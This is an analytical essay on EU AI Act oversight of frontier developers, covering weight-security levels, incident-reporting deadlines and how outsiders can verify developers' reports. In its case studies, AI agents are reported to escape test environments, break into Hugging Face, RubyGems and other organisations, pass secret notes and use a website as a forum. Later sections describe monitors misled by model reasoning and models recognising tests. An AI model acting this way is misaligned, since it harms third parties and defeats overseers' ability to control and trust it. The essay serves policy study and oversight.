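The Code tells developers to describe how far their security follows international standards or other guidance, and gives RAND's report on weights as an example. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

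- **SL1:** amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. RAND's benchmark for this level includes storing weights only on servers and mandatory external reviews.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team tests the defences.
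- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. The benchmark adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.
- **SL5:** top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for this level, credits these attackers with expertise years ahead of publicly known methods.

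Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it. Every Security Goal must cover capable non-state attackers and insiders, the same two groups that distinguish SL3 from SL2. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A signatory that claims only SL2 would therefore have trouble showing that it meets even a minimal Security Goal.

RAND calls the benchmarks for its security levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and says that deciding which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial. Its experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do. An official can therefore assess a claim to meet SL2 with some confidence, but specialists may reasonably disagree about a claim to meet SL4.

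### What developers say in public

Google DeepMind openly uses RAND's security levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Readers can't tell from the framework which level Google has reached.

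Anthropic instead specified types of attacker. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it was applying its "ASL-3" security standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from that month defined the standard as protection against groups such as criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. The standard did not cover states that specifically target the company or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights.

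Anthropic made a bolder claim, that its protection was already in place, and explicitly stated what it excluded. The claim covered the outsiders in RAND's SL3 but only some of the insiders. A Security Goal copied from that policy would omit people included in the Code's definition. Anthropic has since replaced the policy, and the goal it reports to the AI Office may differ from what it has published.

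Neither company claimed to be safe from a determined state. The highest security levels may be beyond what any company can reach alone. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on weights, proposes a national effort by the United States to reach SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly conclude that the top two levels for protecting techniques might require government help, for example with vetting staff.

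Such help could create a problem for European oversight. Measure 7.7 lets a developer redact its Model Report where national security law requires it. If an American company relied on classified advice to protect itself against foreign intelligence services, the AI Office might not be allowed to read about those protections.

### Why a security claim is harder to check than a test score

If a developer reports that its model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, someone with access to the model and the tasks can run them again. No similar test can confirm a claim that criminals cannot steal the model's weights, because the claim covers every method an attacker might try, including methods the developer has never heard of. The claim may also stop being true when an employee leaves or someone finds a flaw in a supplier's software.

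A record with no reported thefts is also weak evidence of good security, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original files in place. SecurityWeek writes that thieves could take and misuse weights "without anyone being aware". RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

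Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has copied a certain model, and a 30% chance that the company would have noticed such a theft. If the company truthfully reports that it has noticed nothing, the official's estimate should fall only to about 7%, because the company would probably have noticed nothing even if a theft had happened. If the company had a 90% chance of noticing a theft, the same report would lower the estimate to about 1%. Evidence about how well a company detects intruders is therefore more useful to the Office than a statement that it has found none.

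RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Those leaks became known because copies appeared online, but an intelligence service that stole a model would have no reason to publish it.

The remaining obstacle is that details of the defences would help attackers, and RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share outside. This is a good reason not to publish network diagrams or a list of unrepaired flaws. It is a much weaker reason not to publish the Security Goal, because a criminal syndicate gains little from knowing that a company plans for attacks by such groups. It is also a weaker reason not to disclose information confidentially to the AI Office. Still, an archive of several leading developers' defences would attract spies, so the Office has a reason to inspect the most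 sensitive material at the company instead of collecting copies.

### Reviews, certificates and red teams

Since outsiders can't test the whole claim directly, they mostly rely on three kinds of partial evidence.

In a security review, specialists examine the systems' design, check settings and records, and interview staff. A good review can establish that the registry of weights exists, that it matches what is on the servers, and that former employees have lost their access. It can also find gaps the company has missed. But it covers only the company's security at the time, and a defence that looks sound to a reviewer may still fail under attack.

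The Code's requirement for outside security reviews is weak. Its stated objective is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer initially decides whether it is. A large developer with a respected security team could conclude that it needs no outside review. The developer includes any available report of a review in its Model Report on the same terms as a report on model tests, but it doesn't have to explain why it used no outside reviewer, as it would for those tests. RAND is stricter and makes external reviews mandatory from SL2 upwards.

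A certificate shows that an outside auditor has checked a company against a published standard. For ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, the auditor checks whether the company has a working system for identifying and treating its security risks. This is useful evidence that basic routines exist. The certificate's scope is worth reading first, because it may cover the service that customers use but not the research cluster where staff train new models. General standards also aren't written specifically to prevent the theft of weights. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive government information at contractors, but these are only one item among several dozen, so a company could follow that standard perfectly and still fall well short of SL3.

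Red-teaming comes closest to directly testing a developer's security claim. If the team reaches the weights, it has proved that a route existed. If it fails, the strength of the evidence depends on how much effort the team made, which the AI Office can compare with the Code's benchmark. Ten professionals working for four months put in 40 person-months, while four testers working for three weeks put in about three. Testers can make up part of the difference if the company shows them its designs and code, which real attackers would have to discover for themselves. RAND expects red-teaming at SL3 to include such access and substantial funding. A developer that reports a failed attack should therefore report the team's size, time, budget and starting access, and whether any systems were off limits.

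Red teams also have to stay within the law, so they can't use some of the methods on RAND's list of ways to steal weights, such as bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Testers can imitate a bribed employee by starting from an employee's account, but this doesn't show how many employees would accept a bribe. They also can't imitate attackers whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge. A red team can therefore refute a developer's claim to meet SL5 but cannot come close to confirming it.

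## Which incidents must be reported, and when

A real failure often reveals more about a model's risks and a company's security than a review does. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but the definition of a serious incident is elsewhere in the Act, and the deadlines in days are in the Code.

### The Act's definition and the Code's list

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms on a short list. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which quotes the list, notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised this. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's Code sets a deadline for each harm on the list and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

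| What the model's involvement led to | In the Act's definition? | First report due under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | Not by name | 5 days |
| The death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

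The deadlines are counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. They are presumably in calendar days, since the Code uses "business days" elsewhere. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, so the company can't wait for proof. The Code also allows for "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't describe any. The deadline is shorter for a hack than for a death, perhaps because an attack may still be spreading when the report arrives, while it can take time to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

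The Code's treatment of cybersecurity breaches is contentious. Suppose a model breaks into a company and copies its source code, but nobody is hurt and no power station fails. Under a broad reading of the Code, the breach is a serious incident in itself. Under a narrow reading, it counts only if it also causes one of the harms in Article 3(49), and the five-day deadline only makes those reports due sooner. The Code's glossary gives the narrow reading some support because it places the Act's definitions above any competing interpretation.

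The broad reading is stronger for signatories because one of the Code's recitals requires the safety chapter to be interpreted in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but notes that this guidance isn't binding. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, can rely on Article 3(49) alone and has no reporting deadline set in days. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta, too, has admitted that its AI systems went rogue.

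Some hacks would count under either reading. If a model disabled a hospital's computers and patients were seriously harmed, the harm to health would be enough. A hack that exposed personal data might infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A hack that only exposed company secrets could count only as "serious harm to property", and it's unclear whether copying a file harms property if the owner still has the original.

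### What the reports must contain

The first report covers the following, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- the material available that shows the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do about it;
- what the company recommends that the authorities do.

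If the company doesn't yet have some of this information, it must record the gap in the report. It can supply a root cause analysis later, describing the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also report any patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, that are probably connected to the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports.

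The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company initially decides when this has happened, so the final report has no fixed calendar deadline. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

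The Code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for the training company Future Prep, explains that this statement addresses companies' incentive to argue that an ambiguous event falls below the reporting threshold, because filing a report looks like a confession. The statement makes reporting less risky, but it doesn't stop the AI Office from investigating what companies report.

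### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, a model might escape from its test environment and reach the internet, but do no damage before someone shuts it down. Hennis points out that the term doesn't appear in the Act.

A near miss alone does not require an incident report. If it suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its Framework and may have to update the Model Report. The company must also consider near misses when it looks for new risks. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss months later, in a revised Model Report or as background to a more serious event.

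The dispute over cybersecurity breaches affects developers' reporting duties. On the broad reading, a developer whose model escapes and breaks into another company must report a serious incident within five days. On the narrow reading, the same break-in may be only a near miss if it caused none of the harms in the Act.

A series of small events can also matter more than any one of them. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which sets separate rules for incidents involving high-risk AI systems, assumes a single system and a single event, although serious harm can build up as several systems interact. The Code is somewhat better on this point because it requires companies to report patterns among near misses, but only in connection with a serious incident.

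### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the company had switched off its product safeguards because it wanted to see how far the models could go and expected them to stay in an isolated environment. The models got out of that environment. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Fortune, 2026) reports that on 9 July, OpenAI's agents entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

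*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that other models and datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers were unaffected. Nobody died, and no account describes any disruption of critical infrastructure.

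OpenAI learned of the incident in stages, so the Code's five-day reporting period could arguably have started on any of several dates. The table shows the deadline that follows from each. The July entries come from the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | Five days later |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team noticed that models in testing had reached the open internet | 31 May |
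| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around OpenAI's network; staff decided that the test could continue | 2 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected too | 21 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and linked it to the tests | 24 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face | 25 July |

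The reporting period most naturally starts on 20 July, when OpenAI first connected its models to the breach. OpenAI went public the next day. On 23 July, two days before the deadline, the Commission's digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The notification probably came earlier still. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before it told the public.

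OpenAI therefore seems to have met the deadline comfortably, if its notification contained what the Code requires in a first report. Regnier declined to give details of the exchange, so outsiders couldn't check whether it did. If OpenAI filed its first report on 21 July and the incident remained unresolved, the first update was due by 18 August and the second by 15 September.

A stricter regulator might count the reporting deadline from 27 June. The breach of Hugging Face hadn't happened by then, so OpenAI could not have reported it. But if the agents' movements inside OpenAI's own network were already a serious cybersecurity breach, a separate report would have been due by 2 July. Whether they were depends on what the agents had done by 27 June and how much the staff who handled the alert understood. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research does not settle this, because OpenAI asked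 the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's models and three organisations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a configuration error had given supposedly isolated test environments internet access. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found the intrusions in a review of more than 140,000 past test runs, which was apparently prompted by the Hugging Face incident.

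The officials who spoke on 31 July said Anthropic, like OpenAI, had informed the Commission before making a public announcement. They gave no date for this contact and described it as information from the company, not specifically as a serious-incident report under Article 55. They also expected both companies to send more information.

Anthropic's deadline therefore cannot be calculated from these accounts. The Code's five days would have begun when the company became aware that a Claude model was involved in the first intrusion, not when it completed the review or confirmed all three. If Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, it had at most nine days between discovery and publication, so it could have informed the Commission on time or several days late. The Code would have allowed a combined report if the three counted as similar incidents within the same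 reporting period, but the deadline for the first would still have applied.

It is as unclear whether the intrusions were "serious" as it is in the Hugging Face case. They fit the Code's item on cybersecurity breaches if the breaches themselves were serious. To apply the Act's definition alone, the AI Office would need to know what happened to each organisation's systems and data, which is the kind of detail an incident report should include.

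### RubyGems

The third case became public without an announcement from OpenAI. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

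OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about exploiting flaws. In the statements Euractiv quotes, OpenAI doesn't say when it first learned of the activity. Without that date, nobody can work out whether a reporting deadline had begun or when it would have expired.

If OpenAI's account is right, there was no breach to report. If the researchers are right that the agents looked for a way to exploit the flaw but did not succeed, the event looks more like a near miss. The Code, at least, would treat a successful intrusion differently. Euractiv's article acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, though its headline presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules. The published facts don't establish a violation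 of the reporting duty.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it reported only the worst of its known incidents. Euractiv also says that OpenAI did not report its agents' use of a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum, but Hennis writes that it did. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because its reporter had direct contact with the Commission. Hennis's legal analysis is useful either way. He found little in the case that fitted Article 3(49), because the website was dormant and there was no sign of injury, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage.

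### Does the Act apply to tests before release?

Even a clearly serious breach would create no duty if the Act didn't apply to the activity that caused it. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers consider testing beyond the Act's reach. The argument has three steps:

1. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.
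2. The intrusions happened during tests, and in the Hugging Face case an unreleased model did most of the work.
3. Since the activity was exempt, the developers had no duty to report what happened, and anything they told the AI Office was voluntary.

The exemption in step 1 does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx explains. OpenAI didn't plan such a test, and it isn't obvious that lawmakers had an accidental escape in mind when they wrote this exception to the exemption. The Commission can answer that the agents were operating on other people's production servers, whatever OpenAI had intended. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of a Euronews report, a Commission official has taken a similar position, saying that the Act may apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

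That reply depends on evidence of an effect on the EU market. An intrusion into a company that serves European customers might count as such an effect if it interrupted the service or exposed their data. If the agents changed nothing that customers used, the effect would be harder to show. The official's position also leaves open whether an effect in the EU only brings the activity under the Act or also makes the incident reportable. A reportable incident would still have to involve one of the harms in the definition.

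Step 2 is weaker. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names two models involved in the intrusion, a "highly capable, internal-only research model" and GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption for work before release cannot apply to GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, because that model was already on the market.

Article 3(49) covers indirect causes, and the Code covers a model whose involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the harm, so it would not be enough for OpenAI to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part. The company would have to show that the model did not contribute to the breach in any way that mattered. The Code also generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model when it assesses systemic risks, so under the Code it would not help OpenAI much to point out that it was testing the model without the safeguards that customers get.

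For the unreleased model, the Commission would have to rely on the broader argument that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle. Signatories promise in Commitment 9 to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and a recital makes clear that this includes development before release. A developer may also have to notify the Commission of a model during training, and it would be odd if the Commission knew about a model at that stage but had no right to be told that it had attacked someone.

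The lifecycle argument also has limits. A voluntary code cannot extend the law, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. The Code's reference to development "before and after" release also fits a future product better than a model that will never be released. It therefore matters whether OpenAI planned to release its research model. In July, EFE described the model as being in a pre-release phase, while ITPro reported after OpenAI's August report that the company had not intended it for public release. If ITPro is right, the model may never have a release date to separate "before" from "after".

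In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare analysis, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the analysis to support the view that Article 3(49) arguably wouldn't cover the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the analysis's conclusion. Fischer and Presta are right, though, that a breach can fall outside the Article 3(49) definition even when the Act applies to the model. The Commission must show separately that the Act covers the activity and that the harm is serious enough.

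The Commission's strongest argument that the Act applied is that OpenAI's test included the released model. It has this argument partly by chance, because OpenAI could have run the same test with the research model alone. The next company might do that, and the Commission would then have to rely on the lifecycle argument, the effects in Europe or the exception for real-world testing.

A good reason to exempt research is that developers need to find dangerous behaviour before they release a model, and they might test less if every failed experiment brought in a regulator. But a duty to report only serious harm outside the laboratory would not apply to ordinary failures, and it would cover a stage at which developers deliberately remove safeguards, as OpenAI did. The policy argument for requiring these reports is stronger than the legal argument that the Act already requires them for every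 unreleased model.

### A developer cannot report what it has not noticed

Even with a clearer definition, the Code's deadlines would still start only when a company "becomes aware" of its model's involvement, and the Code sets no deadline for becoming aware. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, but OpenAI did not realise its model was involved until 20 July, so those 11 days would not count towards its reporting deadline.

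Outside events played a part in all three discoveries. Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic apparently searched its old test runs because of what had happened to OpenAI. Outside researchers published the RubyGems allegations about four months after the activity. These cases show that a developer's own monitoring can't be assumed to find incidents promptly. They don't show how many incidents developers miss, because only discovered incidents can be counted.

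The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how many incidents a company notices. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year. One notices and reports nine, while the other notices and reports two. The second company looks safer, although its monitoring is much worse. It also has less reason to improve its monitoring, because every additional incident it finds brings more work and more attention from the AI Office.

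The Code tries to address this through Measure 9.1, which requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to help customers and other outsiders report problems. They must also consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, which, as Hennis notes, include searching public forums and software repositories. Such a search might have found the agents' activity on the German-language website. A recital adds that companies should record relevant information before an incident occurs, because it may otherwise be lost or overwritten before anyone looks for it.

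These methods work best for models that outsiders use. The Code defines post-market monitoring as running from a model's release until its withdrawal, so this monitoring doesn't cover internal tests of unreleased models, and users can't report odd behaviour in a model they have never had access to. The victim of an attack may see that software is acting autonomously but have no way to tell whose model is behind it, as was the case for Hugging Face at first.

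A company that missed an incident through poor monitoring could still be asked whether it met its Article 55 duty to "keep track" of incidents, or gave its incident reporting the resources that Commitment 9 requires. The AI Office would then have to judge how the company looked for incidents, as well as when it reported them. It would need to examine which test runs the company logged, how long it kept the logs, who received the alerts and what those people had the authority to stop. In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue.

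## What it means to verify a report, and why outsiders find it hard

A developer that has missed an incident can send the AI Office an inaccurate report in good faith. The Office needs evidence beyond the report to discover the error.

Verifying a report means checking whether its claims are true, using evidence that the reporting company does not control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside audits of AI companies, defines verification more loosely as confirming whether a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true. Control matters because a company can support a false claim with false evidence, or make the same mistake in both. But control is a matter of degree. For example, when an outsider tests a model through the company's online service, the company still decides which version answers.

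When a developer files a Model Report, the Office learns what the developer claims. The Office needs to know the claims before it can check them, but disclosure alone doesn't show whether they are true.

A reviewer checking for consistency compares the claim with the developer's other statements and judges whether the argument is coherent. This can reveal, for example, that a report places a model below a risk tier on one page and gives a score above that tier on another. METR (2026) went further in its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, because Anthropic also shared non-public material, but that material still came from Anthropic. A reviewer who relies on the company's documents can conclude only that the argument is sound if the facts are as stated.

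Certification, for instance under ISO/IEC 27001, checks whether a company meets a standard without verifying each claim the company makes, so a certified company can still report a wrong test score.

### Correct and complete

A report can contain something untrue or leave something out. Nuclear inspectors check states' declarations about their nuclear material for what they call "correctness" and "completeness".

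Anthropic's account of its own incidents fell short on both, apparently without intent to mislead. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) listed the three break-ins the company had found in 141,006 test runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January 2026. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and staff found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

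In the July post, Anthropic also said the models carried out the attacks because they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It regrets making such strong claims about a model's beliefs based solely on what the model wrote.

The two faults needed different checks. Anthropic tested the explanation by taking transcripts it already had, editing the evidence in front of the model and running it again from that point. Even careful study of those transcripts would not have uncovered the January incident, because the January run wasn't among them.

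Completeness is usually harder for an outsider to check. A single omission disproves a claim that a report is complete, but confirming the claim requires a full list compiled independently of the report. Computing records could help. Suppose a developer's records show 10,000 hours of computing time on safety tests before a launch, and the tests in its Model Report account for 6,000. The other 4,000 may have gone on crashed runs, or on a test whose result the company disliked. An inspector could ask about the gap, though it doesn't prove that the company left anything out.

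### What would prove a claim wrong

Most of what developers report falls into four kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence to refute it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test result | "The model answers 30% of these virology questions correctly" | A repeat under the same conditions gives a clearly different score, or the records show scoring errors | The same model version, questions, code and settings |
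| A safeguard's strength | "Users cannot get weapon instructions past our filter" | One reliable way around the filter | The protected model, and permission to attack it |
| A company practice | "Staff review every security alert within a day" | An alert that waited longer | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| The absence of incidents | "No model left its test environment this year" | One that did | Complete logs, or a victim who noticed |

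Except for the test result, these examples are all claims about every possible case. The claim that criminals cannot steal a model's weights covers every possible attempt, so no number of failed attempts can fully confirm it. A developer can make such a claim easier to check by narrowing it. If a developer reports that "the filter blocked 99% of these 2,000 attempts", somebody else can repeat the test, although attackers won't limit themselves to those attempts.

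Even when outsiders can repeat a test and get the same result, the test may be a poor measure of risk. The European Commission's Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, but also to have internal validity (the result is accurate within the test setting) and external validity (the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere). If a virology test is too easy or too unlike real laboratory work, outsiders can reproduce the score and still learn little about how dangerous the model is.

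A developer's internal practices leave few traces outside the company. For example, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) welcomed OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training pressures a model to conceal its intentions. Asking the model questions cannot confirm that OpenAI follows this policy.

### Can outsiders verify a self-report at all?

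Sceptics argue that outsiders see only the evidence a developer has selected, because the developer chooses the tests, holds the logs, and decides who may examine the model and on what terms. The developer may also be mistaken about its own model. The evidence could therefore look much the same whether the report was true or false. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the precise conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings.

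Developers choose most of their own tests, but the Code names four risks that signatories must always assess, and it usually requires outside evaluators to run tests as well. Once a model is on sale, anyone with access can design new tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. Three had no company involvement, and all three concerned models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers have much more control over the testing of unreleased models and of versions without safeguards, from which an evaluator can learn most about what a thief could do with the weights.

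Logs of an internal test normally exist only on the servers of the developer and any testing partner. If the test reaches another organisation's systems, that organisation may have records too, but it has to notice them. When Anthropic published its July post, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had also not noticed that the test environments were connected to the internet.

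Developers usually attach conditions to access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and says their review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and credit to run their models.

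Evaluators can make such restrictions less damaging by reporting them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, except where noted. Readers can't see what is missing, but they have METR's judgement, rather than the companies', of whether it mattered. The Commission is in a better position than METR because it has the legal power to demand access.

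Defenders of self-reporting can reply that a developer's control over the evidence matters less if lying is expensive. The Commission can impose fines, false statements may be exposed later, and other people can repeat tests on released models. How much this deters lying depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a false statement would let a company launch a month early and earn an extra EUR 20 million, while exposure would cost it EUR 200 million in fines and lost customers. On money alone, lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 10%. The chance is probably much higher than 10% for a score that any researcher can reproduce, but it may well be lower for a claim about how quickly staff reviewed alerts, unless an employee speaks up.

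The reply works against developers that lie knowingly, but not against one that believes its own false report. Heavy penalties might make that developer check more carefully before reporting, but they might also encourage it to write so vaguely that nobody can prove it wrong. Later discovery can also come too late to affect a release. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, so anything it told regulators when it released that model can't have included the incident.

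The sceptical argument is therefore overstated, because outsiders can check a good deal of what a developer reports about how a released model behaves. Without legal powers or the developer's cooperation, they can check very little about what happened inside the company, and claims that something did not happen are the hardest to check. Cooperation can help even before an outsider has read anything, as Anthropic's preparations for METR did, but outsiders must still take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

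### What five random samples can reveal

The Code requires at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, which seem to offer a way around the developer's control of the logs. If a flaw affects a share p of outputs, the chance that one random output is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is flawed is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

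| Share of outputs with the flaw | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Five samples are almost certain to reveal a flaw that affects half the outputs and to miss one that affects one in a thousand. If all five look clean, the Office can be 95% confident only that a given flaw affects less than about 45% of outputs.

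The table assumes that the reader recognises every flaw. An official who spots only half of them would need 598 samples instead of 299 to have the same chance of catching a flaw in 1% of outputs. But the five-sample rule applies to each evaluation, so a Model Report with 60 evaluations contains 300 samples, and a flaw that affects 1% of outputs in all of them would probably appear in at least one sample. The Office could also reasonably use its right to further samples to request 300 from one important evaluation. It would be better for the Office to choose the run numbers itself, because a company that draws its own samples could keep drawing until it got a favourable set.

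Serious incidents can be far rarer than one in a hundred. Anthropic's July review found problems in six of the 141,006 runs, and four of those six runs attacked the same organisation. A random sample of five runs would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one of the six. A 95% chance of including at least one would have required a sample of about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. Reading them would be slow, because each run in which Claude attacked a real system involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity.

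BTW Media warns against treating six in 141,006, or three incidents in 141,006, as a general failure rate, because the runs differed in model, configuration and date. The calculation doesn't assume a general rate, since it concerns only what a random sample of this collection would have contained. The January incident was not in the collection, so a sample of any size could not have included it.

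The Code's five-sample rule is meant to help people interpret test results, not to detect incidents.

Finding rare events requires searching the whole record for signs of them. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. After finding the fourth, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. That scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

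Such a search covers far more than any sample, but it can miss whatever its designers didn't think to look for. In this case the developer also used its own model for much of the reading, and AI reviewers can be misled. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the most worrying of the incidents because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An outside inspector could test such a search by planting records of invented incidents and counting how many it catches.

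### Models that recognise a test

Even an outsider with access to the model, the tests and complete logs may get misleading results, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about where the records came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

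These scores come from asking models whether they are being tested. A model that answers correctly may never consider the question unprompted, or may consider it without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test separately from changing safety-related behaviour. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

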